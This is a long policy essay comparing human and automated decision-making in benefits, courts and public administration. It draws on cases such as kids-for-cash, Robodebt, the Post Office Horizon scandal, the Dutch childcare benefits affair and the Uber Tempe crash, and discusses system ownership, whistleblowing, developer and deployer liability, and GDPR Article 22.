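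In November 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency must let claimants answer the accusation. The judges saw "a distinct dignitary harm" in denying people that chance (Associated Press, 2018). Court orders restored benefits to about 230 people, and a 2023 agreement allowed about 500 others to ask for another hearing. It was August 2024 before the agency's commissioner, in a letter to a senator, stopped collecting the money that former clients supposedly owed and promised refunds (Social Security Administration, 2024). Amy Jo Hicks, whose case produced the 2018 ruling, was back before the same court in December 2025, according to Casemine's *Immediate Awards of SSI Benefits After Agency Confession of Error*. The correction has taken longer than the fraud, which lasted about seven years. This is partly because the agency tried to correct individual injustices with a blanket rule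 about evidence, much as badly designed software would have.

### Kids for cash

In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, Judge Mark Ciavarella ran the juvenile court, and Michael Conahan, as president judge, controlled the budget and the courthouse. Conahan removed funding from the county's detention centre, which closed, and promoted a private one, where Ciavarella sent children. The two judges took about $2.6 million from its owner and builder, according to the charges set out by the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice (2010), which the state created to investigate the case.

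Ciavarella toured local schools to tell pupils how he would punish them if they misbehaved, and he carried out those threats. The commission found that he "judged by a formula" when the law called for an individual evaluation. In 54% of his juvenile cases between 2003 and 2008, the child had no lawyer. Cleland (2018), the judge who chaired the commission, recounts one hearing in his speech *Remembering ‘Kids for Cash’*. An 11-year-old boy owed $488.50 in fines, and Ciavarella asked whether he had the money. He did not, so he left in handcuffs and leg shackles and spent two months in a wilderness camp. According to Cleland, Ciavarella was responsible for about 20% of all the children placed in facilities in Pennsylvania, although the county had only about 2.5% of the state's population.

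Many people saw what was going on. In 2001 an appeals court overturned one of Ciavarella's decisions because he had not told a 13-year-old about the right to a lawyer, and Ciavarella told a local newspaper that he would never do it again. Published state statistics showed that about half of the county's young defendants had no lawyer, and prosecutors, public defenders and probation officers watched the hearings. Some of them feared retaliation, and others did not know where to complain or doubted that complaining would help. The board that disciplines judges received a complaint about Conahan in 2006 and brought no public charges.

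In April 2008 the Juvenile Law Center, a legal charity, asked the state supreme court to step in. The court refused in January 2009. Federal prosecutors charged both judges 18 days later, and the court then reversed itself. Cleland gives much of the credit to local newspaper reporters and to another county judge, Chester Muroski, who had taken his suspicions to the FBI.

Ciavarella received 28 years, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave his expected release date as 2035. Conahan received 17 and a half years and moved to home confinement in 2020 because of the pandemic. President Biden commuted his sentence in December 2024. The state supreme court threw out about 4,000 juvenile convictions involving more than 2,300 children, according to WHYY's *Biden’s commutation in ‘kids for cash’ scandal angers some Pennsylvania families*, but this could not undo the months children had already spent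 in detention. Former defendants and their families won a civil judgment of about $200 million, but one of their lawyers told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that he did not think the judges had the money to pay it.

Dishonesty does not fully explain the harm. Ciavarella always denied selling children's freedom, and at his trial prosecutors relied on racketeering, conspiracy and tax charges that were easier to prove. Cleland assumed for the sake of argument that Ciavarella sincerely believed in harsh treatment. If so, an investigator who looked only for bribes could have cleared him while children continued to appear before him without lawyers.

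### Honest people who disagree

Officials aren't imprisoned for inconsistency, and most people affected by it never find out. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often different American officials granted asylum. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Because the court assigned cases largely by chance and these applicants all came from one country, differences between their cases could explain a small part of the gap but probably not most of it. The figures don't show which judge followed the law more closely.

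*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurance company that wrote up realistic cases and had 48 underwriters, the employees who set premiums, price them independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the typical difference was 55%, so one might ask $9,500 for a policy and another $16,700. The company had not noticed because each customer normally gets a quote from only one underwriter. The errors do not cancel out, because the company loses customers when the price is too high and loses money when it is too low.

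A fixed rule removes this kind of variation entirely. A trained model that produces a score usually does too, as long as nobody changes it. Large language models are less consistent, because they can give different answers when someone resubmits or rewords the same file. Consistency also has little value if the rule is bad. INSS's software treated every applicant for maternity pay alike, and made the same mistake with many of them.

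### The bail study and what came after

The best-known comparison of a model with human judges concerns bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied more than 700,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and New York law told judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, and asked what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

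Researchers cannot just count the model's mistakes, because they can see whether a released defendant came back to court but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If judges jail people for reasons missing from the data, such as a defendant's behavior in the courtroom, the jailed defendants may be riskier than they appear in the data.

The researchers got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Because courts assigned cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, let the model jail the riskiest of them until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results. They could do this because they knew the outcomes of everyone the lenient judges had released. They didn't know what jailed defendants would have done if released, so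 to estimate the effect of releasing them, they had to infer outcomes from similar defendants who had been released and test how far hidden differences could change the answer.

In the simulation, the model could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. But no judge used the model, so the study measured the quality of its predictions, not the effect of using it in court. Judges may also care about things the model did not account for, such as whether a defendant would lose a job.

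Later work supports part of the finding. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) re-examined New York's bail decisions using weaker assumptions about what judges want and know. He concluded that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk that their preferences or private information could not explain.

Contrary evidence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk-assessment tool's score in a randomly chosen set of cases and not in others. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes the analyses of this trial. One of them, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025), found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following the score alone would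 have produced worse ones.

The two results are compatible, because the Wisconsin tool adds up points for a few facts about the defendant and is much cruder than the New York model, and the trial covered one judge in one county. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of how people change as they get used to a tool, so even a good trial may miss what happens in the tool's second year of use. There is fairly strong evidence that a well-built model can predict better than many judges, but this gives a benefits agency no reason to assume that the product it is about to buy is better than its own staff. To find out, the agency would have to give the product and its staff the same cases and check their answers against careful decisions by someone else.

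### How the failures differ

Suppose the benefits agency used to employ 50 officials who each decided 2,000 claims a year and, like the court in Los Angeles, got 4% of them wrong. Together they made 4,000 errors a year, and the system that replaced them makes 2,000. If one official had stopped reading the files and got 10% wrong, the agency would have made 120 more errors that year. If a fault raised the system's error rate to 10%, it would make 8,000 more errors a year. Three months of that fault would add 2,000 errors, as many as the agency avoids in a year by using the system.

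Working hours limit how many cases even a corrupt person can decide. Daugherty was extraordinarily fast but approved only about 1,200 people a year, while INSS's maternity rule refused more than 50,000 in 2022. Robo-signing is a partial exception, because companies had organised the work so that one employee's carelessness could affect thousands of households. The process operated on the scale of software, but it couldn't be tested the way software can.

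A system also repeats its errors more exactly than people do. If one official wrongly refuses a claimant, another may approve the claim next month, but a fixed rule will refuse everyone with the same facts every time. Exact repetition does help investigators, however. The 97 identical forms were strong evidence against Conn because real patients are never that alike. Similarly, an auditor who finds one claimant refused by a faulty rule can search for all the others.

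Rule-based software does not take bribes or get tired, but it also has no conscience. Employees in Huntington reported Daugherty at some risk to their jobs, and Muroski went to the FBI about his own colleagues. If an agency's rule is unjust, the software will apply it until somebody objects, and automation may have removed the people who were close enough to notice. It is hard to say how much their absence matters, because dozens of people in Luzerne County were close enough and nearly all of them stayed silent.

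A 27-year sentence may deter other lawyers, but switching off a program deters nothing, because software cannot fear punishment. Deterrence has to act on the people who bought the system, set its rules or ignored complaints about it, and official scandals over faulty software show how easily such people can blame the machine. Punishment of human decision-makers is also unreliable. Daugherty had about seven years to conclude that he would not be caught, and the robo-signing settlement cost companies billions but did not punish most of the individuals involved.

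An official's reasons do not always make a decision easier to understand, though most people would expect them to. Daugherty gave reasons, but investigators read 110 of his decisions and found that every one relied solely on the forms from Conn's doctors. Software can keep a better record than a judge's memory by storing the exact inputs and the rule behind each decision, but only if the deployer sets it up to do so. INSS had not reliably done this.

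The clearest advantage of a system over human decision-makers is that it is easier to test. The agency can run last year's claims through new software overnight, change only the claimant's sex and see which answers change. Worledge and colleagues ran a similar test on an AI assistant they had built to help courts review default judgments. They changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and the assistant's accuracy did not meaningfully change. An employer can test people with invented cases, as the insurance company did, but this takes up staff time, and staff may take more care than usual if they know about the test.

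A faulty rule in software is usually easier to correct than a bad habit shared by officials. A programmer can change the rule in an afternoon, while 50 officials need training and some will go on as before. A trained model falls somewhere in between, since retraining it to remove one error may introduce others. How easily past decisions can be corrected depends more on the defect than on who made them. The Pennsylvania court could cancel thousands of Ciavarella's cases in one order because his conduct had tainted all of them, but Conn's clients needed individual hearings because some of them really were disabled.

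### When a dishonest person controls the system

These comparisons treat the person and the system as alternatives, but a person, who may be dishonest, still has to choose the system and set its rules. Conahan used his control of the money to decide which detention centre the county would have, and he did not need to sentence any of the children to do so. An official who selects decision software has the same kind of power.

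Automation could also make corruption cheaper. Conn had to pay for Daugherty's decisions month after month and supply a signed form for each client. If software had decided the claims, he might have needed only one payment to someone who could change a rule, or one leaked list of the answers that lead to approval. An employer or insurer could cheat in the opposite direction by setting a threshold that makes the system refuse more people than it should. Each refusal would look neutral, and the staff who sent the refusal letters could be honest.

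Testing is also not a complete defence if the person who configures the system expects the test. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. A deployer therefore needs the protections it would use for payments: two people to approve each rule change, a log that neither can edit, and occasional unannounced tests on real cases.

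### Is it a double standard?

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that governments should compare automated decisions with the human process actually in place. They point out that officials already follow algorithms of a sort, in the form of statutes, procedures and office habits, and carry them out with limited attention, faulty memories and biases. If software does the job better, its remaining errors are not a sufficient reason to keep the human process. They do not recommend automating everything, since software needs a clearly defined goal and enough suitable data.

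Robo-signing makes their argument look very strong. A simple program that compared each affidavit with the loan records would have checked more than the employee who swore that it was correct. But the cases in this section are scandals, and a deployer that compares its software with Ciavarella is using a low standard. It should compare the software with the agency's ordinary officials, given the time and training the agency could realistically provide. The comparison should include what officials do besides deciding, such as noticing that a claimant cannot read the form.

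*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that it is unfair to hold software to a higher standard of explanation than we hold one another. Critics often want to know exactly how a model reached its output, but nobody expects a judge to describe the brain processes behind a ruling. Judges explain their decisions by giving reasons, and psychologists have found that people often construct their reasons afterwards.

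Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. Scale seems a good reason for one. An explanation of Daugherty's thinking would have helped with Daugherty's cases, but an explanation of the benefits agency's rule covers 100,000 claims a year, which justifies putting far more work into it. The charge of a double standard is more convincing against people who would reject a tested system because it lacks a full explanation and then hand the work back to untested officials.

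Comparing error rates cannot settle whether a person is entitled to have another person decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the usual grounds for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part, the need for reasons, and equality. He finds that none supports a general right, because human decisions often lack these qualities and a well-designed system can supply some of them. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would oblige the state to show that its system performs properly.

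Defenders of the right to a human decision do not base it on accuracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect machines to become more accurate than people, but still want people to judge. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should also be subject to the effects of such decisions. A judge who sends someone to prison, for example, knows that judges can be put on trial too. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, similarly argues that how a decision is made matters as well as whether it is correct, for instance whether someone can take responsibility for it.

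This argument is strongest for decisions that condemn a person, such as a prison sentence or a finding of fraud, and weak for calculating the amount of a pension. Even where it is strong, it requires more than a human decision-maker. Human judges had heard every case in Hicks, but the appeals court objected because claimants could not answer the accusation against them. The children in Luzerne County also had a human judge, and he could send them to detention after an exchange of a few sentences. They needed a lawyer and a judge who would listen, and the right to a human decision that Huq's critics defend would have protected them only if it guaranteed both.

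## Naming who answers for the system's decisions

In Luzerne County, Judge Ciavarella sent children to detention in person, so it was clear who had made each decision. Responsibility is harder to assign when software refuses a benefit. One person wrote the rule, another bought the program, a third set the savings target and a fourth answers the complaints, and each can honestly say that someone else made the decision.

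Before an automated system runs, its deployer can name one senior person, the system's owner, who answers for its results and can stop it. Official inquiries in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands have examined what happens when a system has no owner, and when the people in charge would rather not hear about faults. In each country, staff knew of serious problems for years before anyone with the power to act did so.

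### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with the tax office's figures, which usually covered a whole year. If the two did not match, the department asked the person to explain. When someone did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. This method is called income averaging.

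Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 from the department, although every report she made was true.

The software worked as officials had designed it, and the fault lay in the design. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the Department of Human Services used it, did not give accurate results. It was also unlawful. The Department of Social Services asked for legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, there is no evidence that anyone passed this on at the time to Human Services, which built the system. If one person had been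 answerable for the whole scheme, including its legality, that person would have had to ask for the advice before the first debt notice went out.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Poor communication does not explain why the scheme continued. Tribunal members struck down averaged debts in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department did not appeal, so no published ruling drew attention to the problem.

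Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, had expected to find out how such an unreliable method came into use. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis, she wrote in the preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). According to the Goulburn Post, her report found that one minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme.

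The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reported. The commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted Holmes's conclusion that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

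A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers argued that the commission had uncovered evidence missing from the first case. Sanctions on individuals have been slower and lighter. Holmes referred some people for civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter, according to The Standard's *Key findings of the robodebt inquiry*. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025.

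### Horizon

The Post Office's Horizon software, unlike Robodebt's, often miscalculated. From 1999 it kept the accounts of thousands of British post offices, many run by self-employed subpostmasters who had to make up any shortfall. Bugs in the software, which Fujitsu supplied, made the accounts show gains and losses that did not exist. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, wrote in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* that he was satisfied that a number of employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

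Many accounting systems have bugs. Horizon's led to criminal convictions because the Post Office treated the system's figures as proof. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, watched a shortfall double as she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay about £36,000.

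When the Court of Appeal cleared Hamilton and 38 others in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss, and left the accused to prove that no money was missing. Subpostmasters could hardly do this, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have revealed a bug. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't.

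In July 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had known about bugs but left them out of evidence that supported prosecutions. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but it did not share the advice with the people it had already convicted, whose lawyers first saw it in 2020.

About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, and there is a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of the scandal, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024. When the government replied to the inquiry's first volume in October 2025, 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion in compensation, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. The largest compensation scheme closed to new applicants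 on 31 January 2026.

The inquiry has not yet published its full account of who was responsible. Volume 1, published in July 2025, covers compensation and the human cost. In it, Williams concluded that senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Later volumes will cover what executives knew and when, but by July 2026 the inquiry had announced only the first on its website. The rest could not appear before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, and the police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

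Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, said in a Post Office statement (2025) that "lots of people made choices over two decades". That is probably true, and it will make it hard for prosecutors to show what any one of them knew. But a named owner would not have been enough. The Post Office ran Horizon, claimed to be the victim of the losses and brought the prosecutions, so its leaders had a strong interest in believing the system's figures. Someone outside that chain of command also needed to see Fujitsu's list of known faults.

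### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk of error, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why the model had selected a family.

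The model discriminated, but it only selected people for checks, and officials caused most of the harm. They read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, so an error worth a few hundred euros could create a debt of tens of thousands of euros. In some fraud investigations, they stopped payments to every family using a suspect childcare agency and expected honest families to prove their innocence. The courts accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019.

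Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly towards about 300 such families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's handling of the same families that August, but the government conceded the main point only after two more years of work by journalists, lawyers and members of parliament.

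In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since accepted more than 40,000 as victims. Statistics Netherlands later counted over 2,000 children from these families who had been placed in care, though it did not establish that the debts were the cause.

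The entire cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte won the election two months later and remained prime minister. Prosecutors also decided in January 2021 not to charge the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality, so one part of the state paid another. Compensation starts at €30,000 per parent, and the government's plans for completing it run into 2027. Palmen joined the government in December 2024 as the state secretary in charge of redress.

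A cabinet's resignation is a heavy political penalty, but it does not settle who should have acted on Palmen's memo. Someone named to answer for the system's decisions would have had to reply to the memo in writing.

### The moral crumple zone

When no one has named an owner for a system's decisions, the person closest to an accident tends to get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, despite having had limited control over what the system did.

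One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but the people who designed the panel had made those mistakes likely.

The idea is harder to apply to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong, but she was looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone.

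According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

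The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. Uber had also disabled the car maker's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. They also found that Uber had contributed to the crash. The company had no safety division and had assessed the risks inadequately. It had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one, who had to watch an empty road for hours. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The board also criticised Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

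In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, lost its permission to test in Arizona and sold its self-driving business at the end of 2020.

The case fits Elish's description imperfectly, because Vasquez had a working brake and a clear duty to use it. But Uber designed a job that required people to keep watching a machine that hardly ever failed, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people cannot do that. Prosecuting Vasquez did not change the job, which would have required someone at Uber who answered for the deaths its cars might cause and who could insist on a second crew member.

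Clerks in benefits offices can also become crumple zones, taking the blame for an automated system's failures. A clerk who signs 200 automated refusals a day will look careless when one turns out to be absurd, even if the agency gave her two minutes to review each.

### An owner with the power to stop the system

At the benefits agency, the owner should be senior enough to switch off automatic refusals without asking anyone's permission. If she has to persuade a finance director first, he is the real owner and the agency should name him instead. She also needs control over enough money and staff to handle claims by hand while the system is off, because otherwise stopping it only moves the harm from people wrongly refused to people left waiting.

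Before the launch, she should sign a short statement of what the system may decide, which law allows it, what error rate the agency expects and how it will measure the actual rate. Robodebt could not have met the legal requirement. The statement is useful mainly because she will have to ask questions before she is willing to sign it.

British banking offers a working model. Since 2016 banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. He had relied on assurances from the company building the system without properly checking that it was ready. Abarca paid this fine himself, whereas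 shareholders bore the much larger fine that TSB had already paid.

One objection is that a single owner becomes a better-paid scapegoat, whom the board can dismiss without changing anything else. This is a danger when the owner has the title but no power. An owner can protect herself by recording what she asked for, such as more reviewers or a delayed launch, and who refused it. If her superiors overrule her in writing, they share the responsibility.

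Incentives are a harder problem. Robodebt began as a budget measure, and Holmes was struck by how far officials would go to help ministers find savings. An owner whose bonus or promotion depends on savings will find reasons to doubt bad news about the system that produces those savings. The agency should therefore have someone else measure the error rate and send the result to the owner, the board and the auditors.

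### Warnings and the people who give them

In Robodebt, Horizon, the Dutch scandal and the Uber case, people with authority received written warnings. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives five days before Herzberg's death to warn that the cars were having too many accidents and that the company was not properly vetting or training its operators.

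A deployer can make such warnings harder to ignore by keeping a log of them. Each entry records who raised a problem, on what evidence, who replied, and what they decided. Suppose an official at the benefits agency notices that 40 people who were refused benefits in one week had all answered the same question in the same odd way. She enters this in the log, and the owner has ten working days to reply. The owner may decide the refusals were correct but must give reasons, and neither the owner nor the owner's staff can delete the entry. Complaints, lost appeals and legal advice belong in the same log, because a tribunal ruling against one decision may apply to thousands of others.

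An outsider can also inspect the log. If an agency makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year and its log holds only three warnings, staff are probably either missing errors or not reporting them. Unanswered warnings are a worse sign, and an auditor can count them in an hour.

People will not write in a log if doing so damages their careers. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, sent detailed objections to the head of her department in 2017, and the scheme ran for more than two more years. Protection for staff like her has to include a way to report problems without going through their own managers, for example to the auditors, and a rule that nobody named in a complaint may decide the complainant's next posting. Contractors need the same protection, since a supplier's engineers are often the first to know about a bug.

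Technology companies tend to describe their internal reporting channels as sufficient. When British legislators asked about researchers who had left AI companies over safety, Meta's Rob Sherman answered that companies have "clear internal reporting mechanisms" and "encourage dissent", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The four cases here support the committee, because each organisation had a channel through which a warning reached someone senior, but none was required to act on it.

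### Developers, deployers and who pays

An owner at the benefits agency can answer for how the agency uses its software, but not for a defect that only the developer could have found. Contracts usually settle who pays for such a defect. Suppose one causes 500 of the agency's 2,000 errors, and each error costs $1,000 to correct, for a total of $500,000. If the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fee of $100,000, the agency pays the remaining $400,000, and the developer has little financial reason to spend more than $100,000 on finding the defect.

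The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and money, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. As it explained in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British law applies mainly when someone puts a system to use, and regulators have no power to test a system before its release.

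*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants to require everyone in the supply chain to take reasonable care, rather than move all liability to developers. Each party's duties would depend on its role and how serious the risk is.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. But the law firm Shoosmiths says that a hospital trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool cannot avoid liability to an injured patient by blaming the developer. Pinsent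 Masons, another law firm, notes that whether the trust can then recover its losses typically depends on the warranties, indemnities and exclusions in its contract.

The taskforce and the committee disagree less than it seems. The taskforce shows that an injured patient can usually find someone to sue. The committee worries that this will be the hospital, and that a hospital buying from one of a few very large companies can't negotiate a better contract. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce also thinks courts can reduce the damages a deployer recovers if it failed to step in when errors first appeared. This seems fair if the deployer could see the errors, but otherwise the rule would protect the developer at the deployer's expense.

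The government had two months to reply to the committee and had made no commitments when the deadline passed in November 2026, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given evidence in February (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He agreed that organisations using AI, including government departments, remain accountable for discriminatory results. He said people who suffer harm can already seek compensation under contract, negligence and data protection law, but admitted he worried about whether regulators could keep up.

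Narayan was less certain about who answers for AI inside government. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him whether anyone was responsible for ethical standards across departments. He said each department was responsible for its own, and a central digital service worked on shared standards. When she asked what powers that service had to enforce them, he said it was not in his portfolio and offered to write to her. Robodebt's legal advice was lost between two departments that were each responsible for their own part.

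The companies were more cautious. At another hearing that day, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that accountability should follow "meaningful control", which could lie with the developer, the deployer, the platform or a malicious user. Sherman declined to propose a legal framework, but expected that a court would ask who had been best placed to prevent the harm. That is close to the committee's principle, but the committee would write the duties down in advance, whereas a court would work them out after somebody had been hurt and could afford to sue.

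Other countries have not settled the question either. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and recent incidents with AI agents have renewed calls for one (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Google both built and ran that system, so the ruling does not decide how to divide responsibility when one company builds a system and another runs it, but it suggests that a warning to check the output will not always shift the blame to the reader.

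The scandals only partly support the committee's argument. The Australian and Dutch authorities were powerful deployers that set their own rules, and making a developer liable would not have stopped either. Horizon is a better example, because Fujitsu's staff knew about bugs that subpostmasters had no means of discovering. Fujitsu accepted in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation, but by late 2025 it had not agreed on a sum.

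A deployer can agree with the developer on who is responsible for what without waiting for Parliament. The developer should answer for defects in the software, for reporting its accuracy honestly and for any change it makes after delivery. The deployer should answer for the rules it sets, the authority it gives the system, the staff who check it and the treatment of people who complain. Some faults arise only from the combination of the developer's work and the deployer's, as when an accurate model is given outdated records, so the contract should name one person on each side and require them to investigate such faults together.

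The contract should also require the developer to report to the owner and the deployer's auditors, within days, every known fault that could change a decision. If the deployer uses the system's output as evidence against someone, that person should also be able to see the list of faults.

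## Meeting the legal tests for human involvement

The owner of the benefits agency's system and the developer can agree on who fixes which defect, but their agreement cannot override the law on human involvement. Laws in Europe and California give people extra protection when software alone makes decisions about them. A deployer that claims its staff make the decisions must be able to show what those staff actually do, and the evidence it needs depends on which law applies.

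### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the European Union's main privacy law since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a pension has a legal effect, and cutting off someone's earnings is similarly significant. Choosing which advertisement to show someone usually meets neither condition.

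Three exceptions allow software to decide alone: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive information.

If a person takes a real part in a decision before it is made, Article 22 does not apply to it. If software lawfully makes the decision alone, under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand a human review afterwards. A benefits agency that claims its officials decide should be able to show, for any refusal, who read the file, what they saw and what they could have changed. If it lets the software decide, it will normally need a statute that permits this.

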